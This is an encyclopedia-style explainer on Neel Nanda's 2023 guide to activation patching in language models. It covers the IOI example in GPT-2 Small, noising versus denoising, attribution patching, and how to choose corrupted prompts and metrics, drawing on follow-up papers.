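# Neel Nanda's "How to Think About Activation Patching" (2023)

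## What is the explainer, and what does it teach newcomers to do?

Activation patching is an experiment for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs a language model on one text and saves its activations, the values it computes along the way. They then run it on a second, slightly different text and, partway through, overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart from the first run. If the answer moves towards the first run's answer, the copied activation carried information that mattered to the answer. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to recover the algorithms a trained network has learned, much as an engineer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

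*How to Think About Activation Patching* is a guide to activation patching by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. He posted it on 4 June 2023 on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, and it also appeared on its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Most of the guide explains how to reason about a patch, with little on how to run one. Nanda introduces it as an excerpt from *Attribution Patching*, a longer article from February 2023. That article presents a quick way to estimate many patches at once, and it grew out of an unfinished project at the AI company Anthropic, where Nanda had worked with Chris Olah and others. Nanda warned that the longer article was technical and would probably interest only people who already knew activation patching, but he thought the excerpt would be more widely useful.

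Because of that origin, the post has no worked experiment, and Nanda instead links to a recap in the longer article. The plainest definitions of the two runs are in a third text, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, which he published in December 2022. He defines the clean run there as the one in which the model gives the correct answer, and the corrupted run as the one in which it does not. A newcomer who wants to try the method needs all three texts.

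### One experiment in GPT-2 Small

The experiment in the recap uses GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, with about 120 million parameters, but it is a transformer, like much larger models. It splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and predicts which token comes next. At each token's position it keeps a list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream. Twelve layers process this list in turn, and each adds its output to the numbers already there.

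Inside a layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, then a block of simple units called neurons transforms the contents of each position separately. Information never moves backwards, so what the model holds at the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens. At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into a raw score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's best guess for the next token.

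The task is indirect object identification (IOI). The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary", the person who receives the bag. The corrupted prompt changes only the second "John" to "Mary", so the correct continuation becomes "John".

The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and caches every activation. They then pick a place to intervene, such as the residual stream at the start of layer 5, at the name after the comma (the "second subject"). Next, they run the model on the corrupted prompt as usual until layer 5, where they replace the 768 numbers at the chosen position with those saved from the clean run. The later layers then work from the altered state, and the researcher measures how much the answer has changed.

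Nanda measures this with the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A positive value favours Mary. The logit difference equals the difference in log probability, because converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same quantity from each, and that quantity cancels. Nanda reports a difference of roughly 3 for GPT-2 Small on this task, which means the model gives Mary about twenty times (e³) John's probability.

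Researchers often rescale the result against the two unpatched runs, so that they can compare it across prompts and tasks:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the clean run scores 3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run 1.5. The patch has moved the score by 4.5 of a possible 6, so the effect is 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. The effect can also fall outside this range. For example, it is negative if the patch pushes the model further towards John than it was in the corrupted run. The same information can sit in the residual stream at many successive layers, and a patch at any one of them may restore nearly everything. The effects of different activations therefore need not sum to 1, and the 0.75 should not be read as this activation's share of a fixed total.

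A single patch gives one data point, so to get a map the researcher repeats the corrupted run with a patch at each layer and position. With twelve layers and the fourteen tokens of this prompt, that takes 168 patched runs. Much of the map is predictable. The two prompts are identical before the second subject, and information only moves forward, so the activations there are also identical and patching them does nothing. At the very bottom of the network, replacing the second subject's residual stream is equivalent to changing the name in the prompt, so the effect must be 1. At the very top, the answer comes from the final position, so a patch there must work too.

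Nanda found that the information stays at the second subject through the early layers, moves during layers 7 and 8, and then remains at the final word, "to". It doesn't stop at "gave", "the" or "bag" in between. He highlights this direct route, along with how sparse the map is and how sharp the change is.

The jump can be explained by an earlier study, in which Wang and colleagues, working with Redwood Research, mapped the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task, and this one has 26 attention heads. Nanda explains in the glossary that some of these heads detect, at the second subject, that the name is a repeat. Others carry that fact to the final position. A last group would by default copy any name in the text, but uses the fact to skip the repeated one and so outputs "Mary". The carrying heads are in layers 7 and 8, where the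 patching map has its jump. The map would look the same, though, if those heads carried only the name "John" and the model checked for repetition afterwards, because the sweep shows where the information is but not what the model does with it.

One pair of prompts is also noisy. GPT-2 Small has a standing preference for "John", the commoner name, and Nanda traces about one logit of it to a fixed bias in the model. A constant of this kind drops out of the normalised effect, since it shifts all three runs alike: take 1 off every score in the example above, giving 2, −4 and 0.5, and the result is still 0.75. It does not drop out of the raw logit difference, and other quirks of a particular sentence may not drop out of either. Nanda's remedy is to run each pair both ways round, with the clean and corrupted prompts exchanged, and to average over more sentences. The code notebook to which he sends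 readers, TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, has eight prompts. He would have liked far more. (TransformerLens is his software library for reading and editing a model's activations, and it makes an experiment like this one a matter of a few lines.)

### Why the two prompts are almost the same

Nanda argues for using prompts that differ as little as possible while still changing the answer, though a newcomer might expect a bigger contrast to give a clearer result. He starts by picturing the model as an enormous number of circuits, many of them active on any given input. On the John and Mary sentence alone, he expects circuits that register that the text is English, that this is the second clause, and that a name should come next. Another would favour names already in the text over new ones, and another would reflect that "John" is two or three times as likely as "Mary" in general.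 Some circuits are so specialised that they almost never matter, such as the neurons in GPT-2 Small for the footer of the terms and conditions of Etsy, the online marketplace. A researcher who looks at the activations directly sees the effects of all the active circuits at once.

Deleting a component does not show very clearly what it does. If a researcher sets a head's output to zero and the model stops answering "Mary", the head may have helped to choose between the names, but it may equally have helped to determine that the answer should be a name, or to process English at all.

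With a well-matched pair, most of that cancels. Both prompts are in English, mention the same two people, and call for a name at the end. The circuits that deal with those facts should behave much the same in both runs, so copying an activation across leaves their contribution roughly as it was but changes the part that depends on who gives the bag. The logit difference similarly cancels shared effects at the output. If a circuit raises the scores of all names, it raises "Mary" and "John" together, and the subtraction removes its effect.

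The other stock example in these texts is about facts. To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a model has to register that the sentence states a fact, that the answer should be a place, and which landmark the sentence is about. "The Colosseum is in" keeps the first two and changes the third, so patching between the two prompts isolates the knowledge about the landmark. Nanda adds that it helps a lot if the prompts have the same number of tokens, because each position in one run then has an obvious counterpart in the other.

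One advantage of this design is that the researcher needs to know little beforehand. They can cancel out the model's recognition of English without understanding how it works. They also don't need a correct theory of how the model encodes a name, because the patch copies the whole activation. Nanda expects the method to work despite quite a few mistaken assumptions of this sort, though he finds it much less informative when the computation is spread thinly over many heads and neurons.

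However, patching between these two prompts cannot reveal how the model handles what they have in common, such as how it knows that the sentence calls for an indirect object. The prompts also change two things at once, because the correct answer switches from the second name in the first clause to the first name. The sweep therefore cannot distinguish a component that tracks the name from one that tracks its position. Nanda wants researchers to know which circuit they are targeting and how well the prompts control for the others, and to ask which parts of the target circuit they have controlled away by accident. To study several circuits, he generally recommends building several sets of prompts and isolating one circuit at a time. This is probably the post's most useful advice for beginners, because the code runs just as smoothly on a badly chosen pair of prompts.

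### From the glossary to the 2024 paper

Nanda mostly contributed an explanation of activation patching, which he kept revising. He did not invent the technique. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) cites Vig and colleagues (2020) for it, while the glossary credits the work of Meng and colleagues (2022) on where language models store facts.

Nanda wrote the glossary because the field's terms were scattered across papers that weren't written as introductions. He meant it both as a reference and as a text newcomers could read from the top, and he named activation patching as one of his two favourite techniques. The glossary describes only copying from the clean run into the corrupted one. By February 2023 he had widened the term to cover both directions, with a separate name for each, and a reader of the glossary commented that its entries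 now looked out of date. In the June post he gives the wider definition and apologizes for passages that still follow the old usage.

Nanda wrote that if a patch from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt flips the answer "from Rome to Paris", the patched head probably held the information about the landmark. A reader commented under the post that this should be Paris to Rome, but Nanda's wording was right. The Colosseum run answers "Rome" before the patch, and an activation from the Eiffel Tower run should pull it towards "Paris". It is easy to mix up which run receives the patch, and the interpretation of a result depends on getting this right.

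The other complaint was about the closing section, which discusses whether a linear approximation to patching makes sense. One reader was confused to recognise its first paragraph from an earlier post on attribution patching, because they had missed the note at the top saying that the whole text was an excerpt. Nanda had introduced the section as interesting in its own right, but he conceded that he had not realised how much it depended on knowing about attribution patching. Newcomers can skip it without missing anything about activation patching itself.

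In July 2023 the scholars of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, received a draft of a fuller treatment, titled "Everything Activation Patching". Stefan Heimersheim and Nanda published the finished version in April 2024 as "How to use and interpret activation patching", both as a paper and as a forum post. They wrote it for people who already had the basic idea. They referred beginners to the exercises of ARENA, a free course in AI safety engineering, and to Nanda's earlier writing, including the glossary. They also referred readers to the earlier discussion of what researchers can and cannot learn from patching, which appears in both the February article and the June post.

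### Where beginners start now

The 2024 paper's directions to chapter 1.3 of ARENA for activation patching are slightly out of date. *New ARENA material* (2026) describes a reorganised course in which section 1.3 covers probing and representations and section 1.4 covers circuits. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) lists indirect object identification as exercise set 1.4.1 as of August 2026. The set still takes learners through activation patching on the John and Mary task. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the set is meant to show people what exploratory analysis of a transformer looks like and to introduce the main ideas of circuits research.

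Students' approach to such exercises has changed more than the exercises themselves. ARENA used to advise students to write the code without an AI assistant. *New ARENA material* now leans towards letting them use language models to work faster and complete only the exercises that seem worth the effort.

The September 2025 version of Nanda's advice on entering the field lists activation patching first among four essential techniques. He wants learners to know each one well enough to code it themselves on a simple model like GPT-2 Small. He advises them to spend at most a month in total on the basics, then move to research projects of one to five days. As a key exercise, he has them give a language model a survey of the field by Ferrando and colleagues, explain each technique to it in their own words, and ask for criticism until they have everything right.

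A university course and an online textbook also use the example. Northeastern University's *Week 8*, from a course on the inner workings of neural networks, uses the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small as its main case study after students have learned patching. *Interventional Methods*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, opens with activation patching and the same sentence. Its corrupted prompt changes the first "John" to "Bob", so no name repeats and the sentence no longer has one clear answer.

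The 2023 post probably isn't responsible for all of this. The John and Mary task comes from Wang and colleagues, and anyone who teaches circuits had reason to take it directly from them. For patching itself, *Interventional Methods* cites the papers by Heimersheim and Nanda and by Zhang and Nanda, but not the post. A student who starts with that textbook will probably encounter Nanda's reasoning in those later, co-written papers.

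## What does patching show in each direction?

The GPT-2 Small experiment copied clean activations into the corrupted run. A researcher can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run. Nanda argues that the two experiments look similar but mean quite different things. The 2023 post and the 2024 paper use different names for them.

| | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the copied activation | clean run | corrupted run |
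| Run that receives it | corrupted run | clean run |
| Name in the 2023 post | causal tracing | resample ablation |
| Result to look for | the clean behaviour returns | the clean behaviour breaks |
| What that result shows | the activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour | the activation was necessary to keep it |

The newer names come from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They advise against "causal tracing" because researchers had used it both for any patch from clean to corrupted and for the specific method of Meng and colleagues, who corrupted their input by adding Gaussian noise to the word embeddings. The name "noising" can also mislead, because the method involves no random noise and takes the corrupted activations from an ordinary run on a second prompt.

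Nanda's example about landmarks uses denoising. Patching an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum run changes the answer from Rome to Paris. The reader who wanted "Paris to Rome" was describing the result of noising, which would patch a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run.

Nanda considers evidence that a component is sufficient much stronger than evidence that it merely matters. If noising a head makes "Paris" disappear, the head may have carried the landmark, or the patch may have put the model in a state it never normally reaches. A patch is less likely to produce "Paris" from a sentence about the Colosseum by accident, because Paris is only one of many cities the model could name. But a sufficient head may not be necessary. If several heads all encode the Eiffel Tower, copying any one of them might be enough, and the model could lose any one of them without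 harm.

### AND gates and OR gates

Nanda explains the difference with two tiny circuits. In both, components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. A component is 1 in its clean state and 0 in its corrupted state. Denoising starts with everything at 0, and noising starts with everything at 1. The table shows the result of patching only A.

| Circuit | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|
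| C = A AND B | C stays at 0, because B is still corrupted | C drops to 0, and the behaviour breaks |
| C = A OR B | C rises to 1, and the behaviour returns | C stays at 1, because B is still clean |

B behaves the same way. Noising one component at a time therefore finds both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, while denoising one at a time does the reverse. Both methods find C. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND gates occur in real models where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates where components are redundant, as with backup heads.

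*How to use and interpret activation patching* has a mistake in its OR example that could confuse a careful reader. Its description of noising says that "only denoising C restores the output" and that "Denoising found only one of the circuit components". Both sentences should be about noising, where patching C breaks the output. The wording matches the AND example above it, so this is probably a copying error. The forum version has the same mistake. The paper's conclusion that denoising works better on an OR circuit is correct.

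Whether a gate counts as AND or OR also depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean. Suppose C = A AND B, so that C is 1 only when A and B are both 1. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1, so C is now 0 only when A and B are both 0. This makes it an OR gate, by De Morgan's law. The model is unchanged, but the patch that used to count as noising now counts as denoising.

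This is why the direction matters little for the John and Mary prompts. Both use the IOI circuit with different names as the answer, so either can serve as the clean one. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and that denoising some head raises the corrupted run from −3 to 1. If the model treats the two names alike, noising the same head lowers the clean run by the same amount, from 3 to −1. The head moves the logit difference by 4 out of a possible 6 in both cases, and with a perfectly symmetric pair, any head would look as necessary as it looks sufficient.

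The symmetry disappears if the corrupted prompt doesn't use the circuit. Nanda suggests considering a corrupted prompt of the form "John and Mary ... Charlie", where no name repeats and the model has no indirect object to identify. Denoising then tests whether one component can get the circuit working while the others stay corrupted, and noising tests whether a working circuit can do without that component. A component may well pass one test and fail the other.

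### Why denoising finds only a cross-section

Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show how incomplete a denoising result can be. In it, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random English words.

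Noising finds the whole circuit. If the researcher corrupts the head, the neuron, or the embedding of either word, the model no longer predicts "Prize". Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel", but the second word is still random. Restoring the embedding of "Peace" leaves "Nobel" missing. The neuron's clean activation already reflects both words, so pasting it in restores "Prize" even though the earlier components are still corrupted.

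A patched activation carries the results of all the clean computation before it, so the researcher can restore a behaviour without patching the components that did that computation. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit. If a circuit has two chains, A → B → C and D → E → F, whose ends must both be right for the model to answer correctly, restoring B and E together is enough, though they are only a third of the circuit. The patch makes A and D irrelevant, and C and F recompute their proper values from B and E. Similarly, in the residual stream map of GPT-2 Small, a patch at any of several successive layers can restore most of the answer because each patch intercepts the same flow of information at a different point.

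Researchers can use path patching to find out how the parts connect. It changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest of the model's inputs alone. In the Nobel circuit, it is enough to denoise the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron together. A researcher who instead noises everything outside the circuit has to leave three connections clean, because the connection from the head to the neuron must also work.

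### Sufficient and necessary for what?

These results depend on what the two prompts have in common. Suppose the corrupted prompt in the Nobel example keeps "Peace" and randomises only the first word. Denoising the head then restores "Prize", because the corrupted run already has the other word the neuron needs. The head is now sufficient, although the circuit is the same. Patching the embedding of "Peace" no longer has any effect in either direction because it is identical in both runs, but the model still can't complete the phrase without it.

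In a similar case from IOI, the heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence depend on both which name repeats and where the names are, which Nanda treats as an AND. Patching the residual stream at the last word supplies only the first of these. The patch still works because John and Mary are in the same places in the corrupted prompt, but it would fail in a sentence about other people. So "sufficient" in a patching result means "sufficient, given everything the prompts share". "Necessary" has the same limit, since noising can only reveal components whose activations differ between the prompts.

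### Attribution patching: estimating every patch at once

Both directions need a separate run for each patch, which becomes expensive when a researcher wants to test every head or neuron at every position. Attribution patching, the subject of the article from which Nanda took the post, replaces those runs with an estimate. For denoising it is

estimated effect = sum of (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

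The gradient is the slope of the metric with respect to each number in the activation, measured in the corrupted run. If the metric is the logit difference, the slope shows how much it would change if that number rose slightly and the model's other activations at that point stayed fixed. The formula multiplies each slope by the amount the patch would change the number, then adds up the results. This estimates the patch's effect by assuming that the slopes stay constant between the corrupted activation and the clean one. For noising, the researcher takes the gradient in the clean run and subtracts the clean activation from the corrupted one.

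Attribution patching needs two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together. Nanda calculates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as long as four, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one, so it is around 30,000 times faster. He concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and look closely only at the important ones.

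On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for the outputs of heads, for the queries, keys, values and attention patterns inside them, and for the outputs of most layers. They were poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer. The estimates are linear approximations, which work best for small changes, and replacing the entire residual stream at a position is a large change. He suspects that the estimates are poor for the first MLP layer because GPT-2 Small uses it as an extension of the word embeddings. Words are separate points in the embedding space, so the slope at one word is a poor guide to the effect of switching to another.

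A linear estimate also misses interactions, which are the A × B terms in the two gates. The AND gate is A × B, and both inputs are 0 in the corrupted run, so the slope with respect to each is 0. These estimates are right about each patch alone, but they sum to 0, while patching A and B together gives 1. The OR gate is A + B − A × B, so each slope is 1 and the estimates sum to 2, but the true joint effect is again 1. Nanda argues in the method's defence that ordinary patching of one activation at a time misses interactions too.

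Nanda is less able to defend the estimate against curvature, which can make it wrong about a single patch. For example, an attention weight might be close to 0 in the corrupted run and close to 1 after the patch. The curve between them is S-shaped and almost flat at the start, so an estimate based on the slope there is close to zero, and an important head looks useless. Nanda worries more about such misses than about false positives, because a researcher can check promising candidates with real patches but won't check the ones the estimate ruled out.

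In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda, systematically tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two common causes of misses, the flat attention curve and cancellation. In a case of cancellation, a component might add 5 to the score directly and take away 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. Overestimating the indirect part by 10% would then shrink the estimate to 0.05. They reduced the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly, and the second by repeating the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero. Even without these repairs, attribution patching beat the other shortcuts they tried. They recommend using it as a filter, then running real patches on the top-ranked components.

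More recent measurements, in Zhang and Wang's *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), are less favorable. They compared the estimates with real patches on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. It was 15–22% on IOI and 42–69% on factual recall. The tasks aren't quite comparable, because the IOI prompts swapped a name while the factual ones replaced a word with a random token, which breaks Nanda's rule about closely matched prompts. But even on IOI, one GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect and 27th by the estimate.

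Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds after the patched component. They correct for this by adding a second term to the formula, which accounts for the curvature along the patch. On IOI in GPT-2, the correction cut the error from 18% to 12%, or to 3% when they divided the patch into five smaller steps. In Pythia-410M, the single-step version overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. The correction covers one component at a time, so it leaves out interactions between components. Nanda originally described attribution patching as a tool for generating hypotheses, which seems about right.

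### Running both directions together

Noising misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates, so an obvious response is to do both. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method for finding circuits. They add a third gate, the ADDER, in which each input contributes its own amount: C = A + B. Removing A from a clean run lowers C, and restoring A in a corrupted run raises it, so both directions find an ADDER. Noising therefore finds all the AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds all the OR and ADDER gates.

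This gives a way to sort the connections in a circuit. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER. The sorting works only if the two searches are equally strict. If the noising search keeps far more connections, it will include some ADDER connections that the denoising search dropped, and the method will label them AND. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues give both circuits the same number of connections, which assumes that searches yielding equally large circuits are equally strict.

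They tested the method on GPT-2 Small with three tasks: IOI, choosing a later year to finish "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and making a pronoun agree with its subject ("Many girls insulted themselves"). They combined it with three existing search methods. ACDC tries removing connections one by one and keeps those whose removal matters. EAP applies attribution patching to connections. EdgePruning uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep.

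The proportions of the gates varied with the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning also found few AND connections, so its circuits consisted mostly of ADDERs. These can't all be the true proportions in GPT-2 Small. The gate labels also depend on the prompts. For IOI, the corrupted prompt replaced the repeated name with a third name. If the clean and corrupted prompts were swapped, the AND connections would be labeled OR, and the OR connections AND.

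Using both directions mainly improved completeness, meaning how much of the relevant machinery a circuit includes. Chen and colleagues deleted each circuit from the model and measured the damage. At sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections, deleting a circuit found with both directions did more damage than deleting one of the same size found by noising alone. The gap was largest for EAP, which finds no OR connections in the noising direction.

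The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. A noising search with ACDC tends to keep one input of an OR gate, and which one it keeps depends on the order of the search, because once it has removed A, the model needs B. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, pairs of noising-only circuits differed by more connections than pairs of combined circuits did: about 22 more with ACDC, 5 more with EAP and 90 more with EdgePruning.

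Faithfulness, or how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on its own, improved much less. The combined circuits did about as well as noising-only ones, except with EAP, where they did better. Circuits from denoising alone did worse. This is expected, because an OR gate needs only one input to keep working, while an AND gate needs them all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the similar faithfulness makes it hard to show their circuits are superior, and describe their contribution as mostly theoretical. Noising is probably enough for someone who only wants a small circuit that performs the task. Adding denoising is worthwhile if they want to know what else could take over.

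All four researchers also worked on *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which later applied the framework. They extracted circuits repeatedly while fine-tuning two larger models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and translated the circuits into logical clauses. A solver then counted the clauses that conflicted between a new task and one the model was supposed to retain. The gates matter because tasks that differ on one connection need not conflict if that connection is only one input of an OR gate. However, the translation turns each ADDER into an AND or an OR, so the solver works with only two of the three gate types. The paper relies on the framework without retesting whether the labels are right.

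Its main finding is that a circuit diagram can become inaccurate during fine-tuning because the circuits move, much more in the attention heads than in the neuron blocks. On an arithmetic task, training only the 800 components in the original circuit worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 components chosen at random. Locating the components beforehand helped more when the task was to remove biological knowledge, which depends mainly on the neuron blocks. A component that patching shows to be necessary may therefore no longer matter after further training.

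## How should the corrupted prompt and the metric be chosen?

Nanda warns about two cases in which a patch merely damages the model, but the score makes the patch look successful.

The John and Mary prompts mirror each other, so the logit difference might be −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Suppose a patch damages the corrupted run so badly that every token's logit becomes 0. The logit difference is then 0, and the normalised effect is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5. The patch seems to have recovered half of the clean behaviour, although nothing in the output favours Mary. Flattening the logits can't raise the effect above 0.5, so a head that reaches 0.9 has done something more specific, but an effect of 0.3 or 0.4 could have either cause.

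Log probability has a similar problem. Suppose that in the Colosseum run Rome has a logit of 100 and every other token has 0, and that a patch drops Rome to 0 as well. All 50,000 or so tokens are then tied, and the log probability of Paris rises from about −100 to about −11. Paris's own logit hasn't changed, but probabilities must sum to 1, so lowering Rome's probability raises the probability of the other tokens. The logit difference between Paris and Rome also rises, from −100 to 0. Nanda suggests that the most principled measure here might be the logit difference between Paris and a city that is wrong in both runs, such as Berlin. That difference is 0 before and after the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda also advise checking the two answers' scores separately when using a logit difference.

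### What each corrupted prompt traces

A patch has an effect only where the two runs differ, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what patching can locate. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation locates where the model represents the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark. To find where the model determines which fact to recall, the researcher patches between two versions of the prompt, one meant to be completed with the landmark's city and the other with its country.

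They also list several corruptions of the IOI sentence. The clean version here is "John and Mary … John", with "Mary" as the answer.

| Corrupted prompt | Answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John | the indirect object's name and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | the name only, because the indirect object stays second |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | where the model represents the names |
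| John and Mary … Alice | none | whatever depends on a name being repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | none | all the relevant components |

The paper mislabels the second of these. It describes the change as moving the names without changing the indirect object, but in "Mary and John … Mary" the indirect object is now John. "Mary and John … John" would fit the description, because it changes the indirect object's position and keeps the name. It would be awkward to use, though, because the answer is "Mary" in both runs, so the clean and corrupted scores would be nearly equal and the denominator of the normalised effect would be close to zero.

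Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of corrupted prompt matters, using 500 IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small. They patched one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary" and measured the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads, which carry information about the repeated name to the end of the sentence, but only one of the three Name Mover heads, which copy a name into the answer. When they instead kept the second "John" and replaced both names in the first clause with random ones, they detected all three Name Movers and no S-Inhibition heads. Both results fit the known circuit, but a researcher who ran only one of the experiments would have missed an important part of it. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend corrupting different words where the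 task allows it.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting in language models, corrupts the prompt "The number of a's in apple is" in two ways. One changes the word to "ada" and the other changes the letter to "p". Each changes the correct count, so the researchers can trace the word and the letter separately.

As a rule of thumb, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes to the prompt for exploring and wide ones for confirming. A narrow change helps show what each component tracks. It also makes denoising more sensitive, because restoring one component is more likely to be enough when the prompts differ in only one respect. It makes noising less sensitive, which helps because noising is usually too sensitive.

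To confirm a proposed circuit, a researcher needs corrupted prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, for example by using three new names. They noise every component outside the circuit and check that the model still answers "Mary". A narrower change would make this test too easy to pass, because noising a component that was wrongly left out of the circuit has no effect if its activation is the same in both runs.

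### Comparing the metrics

The table gives Heimersheim and Nanda's main objection to each common metric. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

| Metric | On the IOI task | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | score for "Mary" minus score for "John" | rises if a patch only damages "John" |
| Log probability | log of the probability of "Mary" | levels off once "Mary" is the top answer; also rises if the model favours all names |
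| Probability | probability of "Mary" | the same push can look tiny or huge, depending on the starting point |
| Accuracy | whether "Mary" is the top answer | hides any effect that doesn't change the top answer |
| KL divergence | distance of the whole output from the clean run's | includes changes unrelated to the task |

The objection to probability is that a component making the same contribution to a token's logit can look trivial or decisive, depending on the token's starting probability. Adding 2 to the logit multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4. This raises a token from 0.2% to about 1.5%, which hardly shows on a plot, but raises one from 25% to about 71%.

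Accuracy distorts results in a different way. Many components usually contribute to an answer, but accuracy may change only for the one that happens to switch the answer between wrong and right. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example that sweeps through the layers of GPT-2 Medium on an Eiffel Tower prompt. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, and its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. A researcher who plotted just one of these metrics could easily overestimate the importance of a single layer.

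Nanda prefers the logit difference because each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, and the logits are roughly a linear function of the total. If Mary is the correct answer, a head that always subtracts 1 from the repeated name's logit therefore adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other heads do. He still recommends computing several metrics, which takes little compute compared with running the model, and trusting the logit difference most when they give different results. The choice of metric matters less for confirming a circuit, where accuracy can be suitable because the aim is to check whether the model still gets the answer right.

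The logit difference is harder to apply when a task has many right answers. Any later year would complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", so Zhang and Nanda added up the logits of all the later years and subtracted those of the earlier ones. More recent studies, including *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), often use a difference in probability for such tasks, but this makes the result depend on the starting point again.

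### Gaussian noise or replacement words?

Zhang and Nanda ran the first systematic test of these choices, posted in September 2023 and published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. They mainly compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: replacing a key word with a similar one, such as one landmark with another, and adding Gaussian noise to the word's embedding, as Meng and colleagues (2022) did in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Adding noise is convenient because the researcher doesn't have to find a similar word with the same number of tokens.

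Meng and colleagues argued that GPT models recall facts in their early-to-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of facts, restoring several neighbouring layers at a time. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the effect of restoring layers peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak was barely noticeable when they replaced words instead. Across the settings they tried, it was two to five times as high with noise.

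The metric also affected the result. With replacement words, the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had less effect than the middle tokens by logit difference. Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak. In Meng and colleagues' original set-up, the peak for windows of five layers was 1.75 times the sum of the five separate effects. The evidence for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts is therefore weaker than it appears in the original plots.

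On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results. Because noise does not always give sharper peaks, Zhang and Nanda do not go as far as calling its results inflated.

Their stronger argument against noise comes from IOI. On clean prompts, the Name Movers give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" reverses the names' roles but keeps this pattern. Adding noise to the second "John" splits the attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. The noise seems to both remove the information and disturb the heads that would use it.

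Restoring the clean values of the S-Inhibition heads brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04 after word replacement, slightly more than full recovery, but only to 0.49 after noise. A researcher using noise could conclude that these heads account for only half of the model's performance on the task, when the low score may come from damage elsewhere in the model. Noise also made one early head that detects repeated names look harmful, although the head helps with the task.

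Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They recommend using replacement words, and adding noise only when no suitable word exists. Their description of a third task, choosing a later year, overstates the disagreement between the two methods. They write that the methods found mostly different heads, but by logit difference each found five helpful heads, and three were the same. Noise did flag three heads as harmful that replacement did not.

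### How probability missed a harmful head

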